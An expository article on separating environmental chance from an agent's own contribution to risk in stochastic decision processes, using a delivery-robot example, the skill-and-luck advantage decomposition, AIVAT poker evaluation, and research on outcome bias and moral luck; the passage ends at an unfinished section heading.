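# Separating environmental chance from agent-induced risk in stochastic environments

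## Chance, policy and harm in a sequence of decisions

An environment is stochastic when the same action in the same situation can have different results. For example, a road may or may not be icy, and a web service may or may not answer. An agent (anything that chooses actions) can therefore have an accident even when it chooses well, or avoid one despite choosing badly. Separating environmental chance from agent-induced risk means working out how much of a harmful outcome, or of the danger of one, came from the agent's choices and how much came from chance in the environment. Harm can be any outcome that the analyst has marked as bad in advance.

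Suppose two delivery robots of the same make reach the same bridge on the same morning with the same information, and both cross. One skids and hits a cyclist, and the other makes its delivery. Since the two decisions were identical, any fault in one was also a fault in the other. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) uses a milder example, where two people pick their favourite lottery numbers and have the same expected winnings, but only one wins.

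An observer who sees only outcomes may blame an agent for bad luck, and perhaps forbid a reasonable crossing. The observer may also excuse an agent because it was lucky, which leaves a reckless habit in place until it hurts someone. This second mistake is probably harder to catch, because people rarely investigate a delivery that succeeded.

Some AI systems make the first mistake about their own past runs. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 large language models in 256 invented worlds, each with a recurring office task and two tools. A log of past runs gave one tool a success rate of 80 to 93% and the other 50 to 70%. Nakayashiki scripted one further run, assigned it a success or a failure, and had a model write a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model, with the log in view, then chose a tool for the next run. When the better tool had failed by chance, sessions with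 the lesson in memory chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions given an irrelevant note instead. When the worse tool had succeeded by luck, the lesson made almost no difference (0.4% against 0.3%).

These were ordinary task failures, not harms, and not all of the 11.6% is clear error. The effect was about 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent of each other, and about 18 points when this was left open. In the second case, a recent failure could be a sign of a real fault. The models also differed a great deal. Three of them never picked the worse tool after the better one had failed, while one did so 39% of the time.

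Judging by outcomes also causes problems in training. A common method rewards a language model only for its final result and gives every step of the answer the same credit. *InT* (2026) points out that this can strengthen steps that played no part in a success and suppress correct steps that came before a later mistake by the model. In a noisy environment, bad luck can also cause a correct step to be suppressed, even if the model makes no later mistake.

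### States, actions and policies

Avoiding both errors requires a description that separates choice from chance. Reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by acting and receiving rewards, uses the Markov decision process as its standard description. A small example can show its parts.

A delivery robot at the start of its route chooses between a bridge and a detour. It skids with probability 0.10 on the bridge and 0.02 on the detour, and otherwise reaches firm ground. On firm ground, the probability of harm is 0.01 whatever the robot does. If the robot skids, the probability of harm is 0.6 if it brakes and 0.9 if it accelerates.

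A **state**, written s, is a complete description of the situation. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to the field contrasts it with an observation, which may leave something out. The robot's world has five states: start, skid, firm ground, harm and safe arrival. An **action**, written a, is an option open to the agent in a state.

The **transition probability** P(s′|s,a) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Here P(skid | start, bridge) = 0.10. These probabilities are "Markov", meaning that they depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. A skidding robot has the same prospects whether it came by the bridge or the detour. If its prospects depended on the route, the description of the state would be incomplete.

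A **policy**, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be random, so π(a|s) denotes the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Suppose this robot's habitual policy is to take the bridge half the time and, in a skid, to brake 80% of the time and accelerate 20%. An **episode**, or trajectory, is one complete run from the first state to the last, such as start, bridge, skid, brake, safe arrival. The policy and the transition probabilities together determine how likely each episode is.

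The same vocabulary applies, more loosely, to a language-model agent that browses the web or repairs code. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines an action as the model's whole response at one turn, and the state as including the conversation so far, the material the agent has retrieved and the condition of the outside systems, which the agent sees only in part. Transitions are random because they depend on how a tool runs or what a web page contains at that moment. Episodes run from about ten turns to more than a hundred, so one final result gives little information about any single turn.

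### Value and advantage

In reinforcement learning, each step can give a numerical reward, and the return G is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Many authors discount later rewards by a factor γ below 1. For harm probabilities, γ has to be 1 because a collision at the tenth step counts as much as one at the second.

The **value** of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward if the agent follows the policy:

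V^π(s) = E[G | s₀ = s].

The **action value** Q^π(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards. The **advantage** is the difference between the two:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s).

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) explains that an action's advantage shows whether it is better or worse than the policy's average action in that state. The advantages in a state sum to zero when weighted by how often the policy takes each action.

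The advantage therefore compares an action with what the agent usually does in the same state. If a robot always accelerates in a skid, accelerating has an advantage of zero because it is being compared with itself. Judging whether the habit is dangerous requires a second baseline that does not depend on the policy.

### Two probabilities of harm

The **own-policy harm probability**, h^π(s), is the chance that harm follows from state s if the agent goes on acting by its policy π. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the same quantity as the "risk" of a state, the probability that the run ends in one of a set of error states. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 in a safe final state. Everywhere else it is the average of the harm probabilities one step later:

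h^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) h^π(s′).

Geibel and Wysotzki also show that this risk is a value function. If an episode receives a penalty of 1 when it reaches an error state and no penalty otherwise, with no discounting, its total penalty is either 1 or 0. The expected total penalty is therefore the probability of harm.

Geibel and Wysotzki keep harm separate from the ordinary reward because a designer who simply attached a large penalty to accidents would not know how probable an accident is under the resulting policy, and could not hold that probability below a chosen limit. Looking for policies with steady returns does not help either. In their tests on a small grid world, returns varied no more under a policy that went to the error states as fast as possible than under one that went straight to the goal.

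For the habitual robot the calculation runs backwards from the end. In a skid,

h^π(skid) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

If the robot follows habit after choosing a route, the probability of harm is 0.10 × 0.66 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.075 for the bridge and 0.02 × 0.66 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.023 for the detour. The robot takes each route half the time, so h^π(start) = 0.049. With a reward of −1 for harm and 0 otherwise, each value is the negative of the harm probability. The advantages are therefore −0.026 for the bridge and +0.026 for the detour, and at the later decision +0.06 for braking and −0.24 for accelerating.

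The **least achievable harm probability**, h*(s), is the chance of harm from state s if every later action is the safest available. It has the same boundary values, 1 in harm and 0 in a safe final state, and a minimum takes the place of the policy's average:

h*(s) = minₐ E[h*(s′) | s, a].

The expectation is over the next state s′, so the agent chooses the action but not the state that follows. In a skid the safest action is to brake, and h*(skid) = 0.6. From the start, the bridge followed by braking gives 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.069. The detour followed by braking gives 0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0218. The detour gives the minimum, so h*(start) = 0.0218.

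| State and action | Chance of harm if every later action is the safest | Chance of harm if the robot then follows its habit |
|---|---|---|
| Start, bridge | 0.069 | 0.075 |
| Start, detour | 0.0218 | 0.023 |
| Skid, brake | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Skid, accelerate | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Firm ground, any action | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With finitely many states and actions, the safest behaviour is also simple. Varonka and Watanabe (2025), in *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, cite a standard result that a single fixed policy, with no memory or randomness, attains the minimum from every state. For the robot, that policy is to take the detour and brake in any skid.

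No policy π can have a harm probability h^π(s) below the minimum, h*(s). *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) compares the two quantities by fixing a tolerance α and collecting the states whose harm probability does not exceed it. The set for any policy lies inside the set for the best possible one. With a tolerance of 0.03, the robot's starting point belongs to the set for the best policy, which has a harm probability of 0.0218, but not to the set for its habitual policy, which has a harm probability of 0.049. The robot could therefore do the job safely enough by that standard, but only by changing its policy.

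Both equations can have more than one solution. Suppose the robot could also park and wait for ever. Waiting leads from the parked state back to itself, so under a policy of waiting the equation for that state is h = h, which is true of every number. The correct value is 0, since a parked robot never reaches harm. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning*, study the same kind of equation for goals that an agent wants to reach. The correct probabilities are always the smallest solution, but a learning program that updates its estimates from its own earlier estimates can settle on a wrong one. Varonka and Watanabe describe the usual safe procedure for a known model, which is to start with zero for every state not yet settled and apply the equation repeatedly, so that the values rise to the smallest solution. There is only one solution if no policy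 can keep the agent circling for ever, as is the case in the robot's world.

The example also shows that one outcome is weak evidence about a robot's policy. A robot that always takes the detour and always brakes still comes to harm in about 218 of 10,000 episodes. The most dangerous policy, taking the bridge and then accelerating, has a harm probability of 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.099, so an inspector who cleared every robot after one episode without harm would clear this one about nine times in ten.

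### Where the randomness comes from

Pan and Schölkopf name the environment and the agent's own policy as two sources of randomness in an outcome. Hidden facts add variation that only appears random.

The environment contributes chance through the random draw of the next state after the agent acts. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025), a set of test environments based on Atari video games, adds a simple example to Breakout. With probability 0.15, the ball bounces off a block without destroying it, however the player moves the paddle.

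The agent adds its own randomness when it draws an action from π(a|s), as the habitual robot does when it splits evenly between bridge and detour. The robot's maker could change that split, whereas the 0.10 chance of a skid comes from the bridge. Similarly, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program that runs it commonly picks one at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a small difference in one token can grow into a different action. Given the same refund complaint, a customer-support agent might ask a question in one run, look up the account in the next and pass the case to a human in a third. An engineer can reproduce an output by fixing the model, its input, the numerical conditions and the state of the random number generator, but a web page or a database can still change between runs.

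Hidden facts can make a deterministic world look random. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives an example from the video game Pong, where an agent could not predict exactly when a reward would come because different states looked alike to it. The robot's 0.10 might also come from a hidden fact. Perhaps the bridge is icy on one morning in ten, and robots always skid on the ice and never on a dry bridge. A robot without a thermometer would still put the chance of a skid at 0.10, while an engineer with a sensor in the road would put it at 0 or 1, depending on the day. If icy mornings come at random and the robot crosses once a day, a log without temperatures looks the same as it would if every crossing had an independent 0.10 chance of a skid.

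## Dividing one outcome into decisions and chance

An analyst who knows an agent's policy and the transition probabilities can divide the result of a single episode exactly into the result expected at the start, the effects of the agent's actions, and the effects of chance. Pan and Schölkopf derived this division in *Skill or Luck?*, where they call the effects of the actions "skill" and the effects of chance "luck".

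### The return as a sum

The derivation starts in a world without chance, where each action leads to exactly one next state. An agent that takes action a_t in state s_t receives a reward r_t and arrives in s_{t+1}. The advantage of the action is then

A^π(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t).

Adding up the advantages of a whole episode gives the sum of the rewards, which is the return G, plus a chain of differences between values: V^π(s₁) − V^π(s₀), then V^π(s₂) − V^π(s₁), and so on. Every value in the middle of the chain appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. The last value is zero, because no reward follows the end of an episode, and only the first one survives:

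G = V^π(s₀) + Σₜ A^π(s_t,a_t).

Random transitions break the cancellation. An action's advantage does not depend on which next state happens to follow, so it contains an average over the possible ones:

A^π(s_t,a_t) = r_t + E[V^π(s′) | s_t,a_t] − V^π(s_t).

The advantage at the following step subtracts V^π(s_{t+1}), the value of the state that did occur. An average and an actual value do not cancel, and each step leaves a gap between them:

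B^π(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = V^π(s_{t+1}) − E[V^π(s′) | s_t,a_t].

Putting the gaps back in repairs the sum:

G = V^π(s₀) + Σₜ A^π(s_t,a_t) + Σₜ B^π(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).

(Pan and Schölkopf include a discount factor. This is their identity with γ = 1, which harm probabilities require, for episodes that end.)

Pan and Schölkopf interpret B by splitting every transition into two steps. The agent chooses an action, and then an imaginary second agent, "nature", chooses the next state according to a fixed policy, the transition probabilities. Before nature chooses, the expected future return is the average E[V^π(s′) | s_t,a_t]. Afterwards, it is the value of the chosen state. B is the difference, so it is nature's advantage. If every action has only one possible result, B is zero and the formula reduces to the simpler one.

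The identity holds for every episode, even one produced by a different policy, as long as V, A and B all belong to the same π. Given the state and the action, B has a mean of zero whichever policy the agent follows. The chance terms therefore average out over many episodes, and the remaining difference between two policies comes entirely from the advantages of their actions.

### The same division for harm

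For harm, let H be 1 if harm occurs in the episode and 0 if it does not, and put a harm probability in place of the value. A positive term now means more danger. With the least achievable harm probability h* as the measure, the effect of a decision is its **excess risk**:

e(s,a) = E[h*(s′) | s,a] − h*(s).

Since h*(s) is the minimum of this expectation over all actions, excess risk is never negative, and it is zero for a safest action. The chance term is the rest of the movement, c(s,a,s′) = h*(s′) − E[h*(s′) | s,a], and its mean is zero. Together they give

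H = h*(s₀) + Σₜ e(s_t,a_t) + Σₜ c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).

Suppose the delivery robot takes the bridge, skids, brakes and still hits someone. The table divides this outcome into decisions and chance twice, once using the safest policy as the baseline and once using the robot's usual behavior.

| Step | Source | Against the safest policy | Against the robot's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm probability at the start | – | 0.0218 | 0.049 |
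| The robot takes the bridge | Decision | +0.0472 | +0.026 |
| The robot skids | Chance | +0.531 | +0.585 |
| The robot brakes | Decision | 0 | −0.06 |
| Harm occurs | Chance | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total | | 1 | 1 |

In the column for the safest policy, choosing the bridge raises the lowest achievable probability of harm from 0.0218 to 0.069, and the skid raises it to 0.6. Braking adds nothing because it is the best option left, and the collision raises the probability from 0.6 to 1. In the other column, braking lowers the probability of harm, because the robot normally accelerates in one skid out of five.

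Chance terms make up 0.931 of the total against the safest policy, and the bridge less than 0.05, even though taking the bridge was the wrong choice and more than tripled the risk of harm. The bridge's share is small because harm was unlikely on either route. Together, the terms must raise the probability of harm from a small value to 1, so if each decision changes it by only a few points, chance must account for the rest. A decision's share of one bad outcome is therefore a poor measure of how bad the decision was. The excess risk is more useful. Taking the bridge leads to 472 additional cases of harm in 10,000 crossings, assuming that the robot does everything else as safely as possible.

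Excess risk also appears in episodes that end well. If the robot takes the bridge, skids, accelerates and still crosses safely, the sum is 0.0218 + 0.0472 + 0.531 + 0.3 − 0.9 = 0. The two bad decisions add 0.3472 to the sum, and good luck at the end subtracts 0.9.

Over many episodes the chance terms average out, which makes the effect of the decisions easier to see. The habitual robot takes the bridge half the time, which contributes 0.5 × 0.0472 = 0.0236. It skids in 6% of episodes and accelerates in a fifth of those, which contributes 0.06 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0036. Adding the unavoidable 0.0218 gives 0.049, the robot's own-policy harm probability. Its decisions therefore account for more than half of its long-run harm (0.0272 of 0.049), although chance makes up most of the total in every harmful episode.

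The Doob decomposition is the general form of this split in probability theory. It divides a random sequence into a predictable part, which is fixed one step ahead, and a martingale, which is a running total whose next change has an expected value of zero, whatever has happened so far. The division is unique for a given record of what is known at each step. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning: a Martingale Approach to Reward Uncertainty* (2020) applies it to rewards in a Markov decision process. For h*, the accumulated excess risk is the predictable part, since the state and the action fix it before the next state occurs, and the accumulated chance terms are the martingale.

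*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when an agent follows the policy used as the baseline, the action terms have a mean of zero, as do the chance terms. The robot's own-policy harm probability therefore has no tendency to rise or fall, whereas the least achievable probability rises, on average, with every unsafe choice.

### Learning the terms from recorded episodes

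In most real tasks the transition probabilities are unknown, and the recorded episodes may come from an older policy than the one under study. Pan and Schölkopf's Off-policy Direct Advantage Estimation is designed for this case ("off-policy" means learning about one policy from data that another produced). It fits three functions, V̂, Â and B̂, so that their sum is as close as possible to the recorded returns.

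Without constraints, many sets of functions would fit, including one that attributes all the variation to nature. The method therefore requires Â to average zero over the policy's actions in every state, and B̂ to average zero over the possible next states for every state and action. Pan and Schölkopf prove that, under these two centring constraints, only the true V, A and B fit perfectly, provided that every possible transition has some chance of appearing in the data.

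The constraint on Â is easy to enforce. The program computes an unrestricted score for each action and subtracts the policy's average score. The constraint on B̂ is harder because it needs an average over next states, which may be too numerous to list and whose probabilities are unknown. Pan and Schölkopf therefore train a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that sorts transitions into a small set of codes, 16 in their experiments. One part of the network infers the code from a transition that has occurred. Another predicts the probability of each code from the state and action alone. A third uses the code to reconstruct the next state, which forces the codes to carry information about that state. The program gives each code a score, and B̂ is the score of the code that occurred minus the average score under the predicted probabilities. Each code works roughly like one of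 nature's possible moves.

A small example from the same paper shows that leaving nature out can bias the estimates. Each episode has a 50% chance of ending immediately with no reward. Otherwise, the agent chooses between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0. Suppose the data come from an agent that chooses each action with equal probability, and the policy being evaluated always chooses the action with reward 1. The policy's true value is 0.5, but fitting only V̂ and Â gives an estimate of 1/3, because the fit has no term for the episodes that end by chance.

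Pan and Schölkopf then trained agents on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 training runs for each setting. The table gives the agents' average scores when they learned from stretches of 32 recorded steps.

| Game | Transitions | Nature term fixed at zero | Nature term learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Random | 215 | 269 |
| Freeway | Random | 58.8 | 62.9 |
| Seaquest | Random | 822 | 1,225 |
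| Breakout | Deterministic | 8,120 | 7,372 |
| Space Invaders | Deterministic | 12,560 | 14,970 |

The term helped in all three games with random transitions, most of all in Seaquest, where it raised the score by about half. It should make no difference in Breakout, and the gap there is within the noise. Unexpectedly, the term also helped in Space Invaders, which has no random transitions. Pan and Schölkopf suggest that the agent cannot see everything that matters in this game, so treating the hidden part as chance is useful. Training an agent with the term took about 15 hours instead of 2.

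A later version of the method, presented in Pan and Schölkopf's *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), needs less computation because it predicts a compressed description of the next screen instead of reconstructing the screen. On 47 full Atari games, the agent reached a normalised score of 2.79, averaged over the middle half of the results. The score fell to 1.75 when the nature term was fixed at zero. Performance was about the same with eight codes as with 16 and dropped noticeably only with four, so a few kinds of luck seem to cover most of what happens in these games.

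These results are all game scores, which show that the nature term improves training. They are only indirect evidence that the learned terms are accurate for any particular step, and someone investigating a single accident would need that accuracy.

### Subtracting luck from poker results

Poker researchers use the same idea to find out who plays better. In 2015, a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance because the luck of the cards affects the results so much.

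*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a way to learn more about a poker player's skill from each hand. When the dealer gives a player two aces, the player's expected winnings jump before anyone has made a decision. AIVAT subtracts an estimate of this jump from the player's result, and does the same for every later card. It also corrects for the random choices of any player whose strategy is known, such as a program that bluffs with a certain probability. It then averages over all the cards that the player with the known strategy could have been holding, because the opponent could not see them and would have acted the same way.

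Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em that a weak program played against itself. The standard deviation of the result was 25.96 chips per hand. MIVAT, an earlier method that corrects only for chance events, reduced it to 21.29, and AIVAT reduced it to 8.10. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified version of poker for which the researchers could compute almost perfect values, AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation using only one player's strategy.

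Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, soon used the method to evaluate their program DeepStack over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. AIVAT's corrections lowered the figure to 486, so the program had been slightly lucky. More importantly, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85%, which moved the result from just over 4 standard deviations above zero to more than 20. With this added precision, Moravčík and colleagues could also reach significant results against individual opponents who had played only 3,000 hands.

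The correction hardly changed DeepStack's average, but it can turn a win into a loss. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a superhuman poker program. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, won 29.05 big blinds per 100 hands. Averaging over all the cards its opponent could have held reduced this to 5.52. Subtracting 9.59 for lucky cards and 13.77 for the opponent's random choices that happened to favor GPT-5.4 left a loss of 17.84. The same corrections turned Claude Opus 4.6's win of 20.94 into a loss of 20.35.

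### What the division depends on

The parts can be wrong and still add up to 1, because the sum telescopes for any set of numbers that assigns 1 to harm and 0 to safe arrival. Suppose an analyst believes that braking in a skid leads to harm with probability 0.3, when the true probability is 0.6. The analyst would then divide the robot's accident into 0.0158 at the start, 0.0232 for the bridge, 0.261 for the skid, 0 for braking and 0.7 for the collision. The total is still 1, but the bridge is assigned only half of its true excess risk.

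Wrong values do less harm in AIVAT, because it estimates an average. If the probabilities of the cards are right, each correction has a mean of zero whatever values the analyst uses, so poor values do not bias the result, although they remove less of the noise and can even add to it. This protection can fail if the analyst tunes the values on the same hands being evaluated. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) did this with 10,000 hands from matches between the poker program Pluribus and human professionals, choosing values that made the results look as steady as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible, since one player's winnings are another's losses. By tuning the values differently, they could also "prove" for each player either that the player had won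 or that the player had lost. They advise fixing the values before looking at the data.

Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand in raw chips, but its developers' AIVAT analysis turned this into a gain of 48. Kim and Sandholm accept that analysis as correct, but the reversal shows how much the result can depend on the values used. Outside poker, an investigator who chose harm probabilities after seeing an accident could similarly shift blame between the agent and chance, perhaps unintentionally.

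In the identity, everyone except the agent also counts as nature. The 0.6 chance of harm after braking may include a cyclist who was looking at a phone or a second robot that failed to stop, and their decisions go into the chance terms along with the ice. AIVAT treats other players differently from nature only when their strategies are known, as GTO Wizard AI's was. The identity also assumes that nature's policy stays fixed. If other drivers learn to keep away from the robot, the transition probabilities change and the old values no longer apply.

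The split also depends on whether the state includes facts the agent can't see. Suppose an agent has to guess which side of a coin under a cup is up. If the state includes the coin, a correct guess raises the chance of success from one half to 1, and this increase is counted entirely as skill, though most people would call it luck. In their 2026 paper, Pan and Schölkopf avoid this result by replacing the state with the history of what the agent has observed and done. The guess then leaves the chance of success at one half, and the whole change comes when someone lifts the cup. The identity still holds exactly, but "nature" now covers hidden facts coming to light as well as random events.

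The division also depends on the baseline policy, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which baseline is fair. If a robot always takes the bridge and always accelerates, using its own policy as the baseline makes all its accidents look like bad luck on top of a starting probability of 0.099. With the safest policy as the baseline, the same two decisions add 0.0472 and 0.3.

### How much was luck over many games

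People often want a single figure for how much chance affects a whole activity. In the United States, for example, the legality of online poker can depend on whether it is mainly a game of chance or of skill. A natural measure is the share of variance in results that comes from chance, which can be calculated in more than one way.

One way to make this division uses the step-by-step terms. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the variance of the return equals the average squares of the action terms plus those of the chance terms. For the habitual robot, the variance of harm is 0.0466, and its choices contribute 0.0015 of that. By this measure, chance accounts for about 97% of the variance.

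Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, calculate it differently. They imagine fixing all the chance events in advance, for example the order of the deck, and letting the players play the same deal many times. The contribution of chance is the variance of the average result from one deal to the next. Cloud and Laber applied this to the hands that professionals had played against DeepStack, with a neural network to estimate the average result for each deal. Chance alone typically explained between 0 and 2% of the variance. (One player came out at 48.5%, but on the basis of 76 hands.)

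This does not mean that poker involves almost no luck, because most of the variance came from the players' own randomness and from how it combined with the cards. For example, a strong hand is worth far more if the opponent bets everything than if the opponent folds. Cloud and Laber illustrate the problem with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which chance picks the opponent's move. If the player picks each move with equal probability, the average result is zero whatever chance has picked, so the contribution of chance is also zero. Yet if chance picks each move with equal probability, nothing the player does can change the expected result.

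The two methods can give very different results for the same robot. If we settle every chance event in advance, separately for each route and each reaction to a skid, chance alone explains about 45% of the variance in harm and the robot's choices alone explain about 2%. The remaining 53% depends on both together, since a skid set to happen on the bridge matters only if the robot goes there. The step-by-step method assigns nearly all of this joint part to chance, because each chance event comes after the robot's choice. This raises the share due to chance to 97%. Both the 45% and the 97% are correct.

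Neither figure measures decision quality. The robot that always takes the bridge and always accelerates makes no random choices, so both methods assign all of its variance to chance, even though its harm probability is more than four times the minimum.

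## Bad outcomes and bad decisions

An accident can follow a good decision, so it seems fairer to judge a decision by the risk it took than by its result. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent controls which action it takes, but not which of the possible results follows.
2. For a judge who knows the situation, the action and the probabilities, the result adds only chance.
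3. A judgement of a decision should not depend on chance.
4. Therefore, for such a judge, the result adds nothing to the judgement.

The first premise is mostly right. A result can also depend on what the agent does later. For example, a robot that skids on the bridge can still brake, but braking is a separate decision with its own risk. An agent that picks its action at random is a harder case, because it is unclear whether it controls which action it picks.

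The second premise holds by definition in a Markov decision process, where a careless robot and a careful one that take the same action on the same bridge are equally likely to skid. People judging real decisions often don't know the situation, the action or the probabilities, so they can learn something from the result.

The third premise is a claim about what a judgement is for. Many people break it in practice, and some philosophers reject it.

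### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people judge decisions by their results even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. They gave 20 students a list of medical cases. In one, a man of 55 has a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students rated this decision at two separate points in the questionnaire, once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one. On a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), the average rating was 0.85 after the success and −0.05 after the death.

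The students might have suspected that the physician knew something more. In another of the five experiments, 40 people therefore rated choices about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, on a scale from 30 to −30. Giving up a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 when the gamble paid off and −6.5 when it didn't. The ratings also depended on how a rejected gamble would have turned out. Taking the sure $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

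In the last experiment, the better decision came with the worse result. Students read about a classmate who drew cards on behalf of them both, with $20 each for a red card. In one version, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. A red card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it, so switching was wiser after a loss than after a win. Yet when both draws won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again, and one became less willing. When both draws lost, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

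In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77. They calculated that the original differences were 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient. The students in 1988 saw both versions, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which may be why their differences were smaller.

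It is less clear that people are breaking their own rules. After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight students whether outcomes should count, and seven said no. In the replication, only 44 people said no, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). Some may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which any decision-maker should consider, but others probably reject the third premise. Even the 44 who said no rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success.

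### Moral luck

Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases where chance seems to change how much blame or credit a person deserves. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel started the modern debate in 1976 with two papers, both called *Moral Luck*.

Nagel considers a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he will regret only a minor lapse, although he was just as negligent. This difference in blame conflicts with the principle that people are to blame only for what they control. Nagel does not think we can apply the principle strictly and ignore the child's death, because people don't fully control their characters or the situations they face either, and almost nothing would be left to judge.

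Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. Williams argues that only success could justify this choice, and the painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed. If Williams is right, some decisions have no final verdict when they are made.

Michael Zimmerman replies in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002) that results change what people are responsible for, but not how much they are to blame. Suppose two people each shoot at a victim, and a bird intercepts one of the bullets. Only the other shooter is responsible for a death, but Zimmerman holds that both are equally blameworthy. His distinction fits the robots well. If two robots take the same bridge and only one hits a cyclist, only that robot has caused an injury, but their excess risk is the same.

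Much of this dispute is about blame, punishment and what a person should feel afterwards. Someone deciding whether to let a robot cross again needs to know how risky that would be, and can leave the question of blame open.

### When the result is evidence

A judge who does not know what risk the agent took has a better reason to look at results. Baron and Hershey themselves accept that, when we know only the outcome, it is reasonable to suspect at first that bad decisions led to a disaster such as a space-shuttle accident.

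Suppose an inspector knows that a robot always brakes in a skid, but not whether it took the bridge or the detour. The probability of harm is 0.069 on the bridge and 0.0218 on the detour, so harm is about three times as likely on the bridge. If the inspector thought both routes equally likely beforehand, one harmful episode raises the probability that the robot took the bridge from 50% to 76%. If only one robot in ten takes the bridge, the probability rises from 10% to 26%, so the detour is still more likely.

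A safe arrival is much weaker evidence. Its probability is 0.931 on the bridge and 0.978 on the detour, which favours the detour by only 1.05 to 1. Investigating accidents more often than successes is therefore reasonable when harm is rare.

Once the inspector has checked the robot's log, the accident adds no evidence about what the robot chose. If the log shows that the robot took the bridge, the excess risk is 0.0472 whether or not anyone was hurt, and marking the robot down again for the accident would count the same fact twice. The accident could still show that the bridge is more dangerous than anyone thought, which would be a reason to change future decisions but would not make this one worse.

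### Three baselines

A judge who knows all the probabilities must still choose what to compare the agent with. The table covers three robots, each of which always behaves the same way. It compares each robot with the safest policy, the robot's own average, and a stated default, which here is a company rule to take the bridge and brake in a skid.

| Robot | Chance of harm | Compared with the safest policy | Compared with its own average | Compared with the company rule |
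|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, brakes | 0.0218 | 0 | 0 | −0.0472 |
| Bridge, brakes | 0.069 | +0.0472 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge, accelerates | 0.099 | +0.0772 | 0 | +0.03 |

The safest policy is a misleading baseline if that policy is to not do the job. If the robot could stay in its depot and harm nobody, the lowest achievable probability of harm would be zero, and the careful robot on the detour would have an agent-induced risk of 0.0218 just for making deliveries. The analyst can fix this by comparing the robot only with policies that complete the delivery.

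Scoring an agent against its own average hides bad habits, which is why the three robots all score zero. It can also give the same action different scores. Suppose two robots always brake, but one takes the bridge every day and the other takes the detour 99 times in 100. On the one day the second robot takes the bridge, it scores +0.0467, while the first scores zero for an identical crossing. This baseline can show that an agent has departed from its usual behaviour, but not whether that behaviour is acceptable.

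If the comparison uses a stated default, the answer depends on who chose that default. Under the company rule, a robot passes even though it is three times as dangerous as it needs to be. Defaults that sound cautious can also be bad in some states. Stopping and waiting is harmless in a depot but could be the worst option halfway across a busy bridge.

### What the agent could have known

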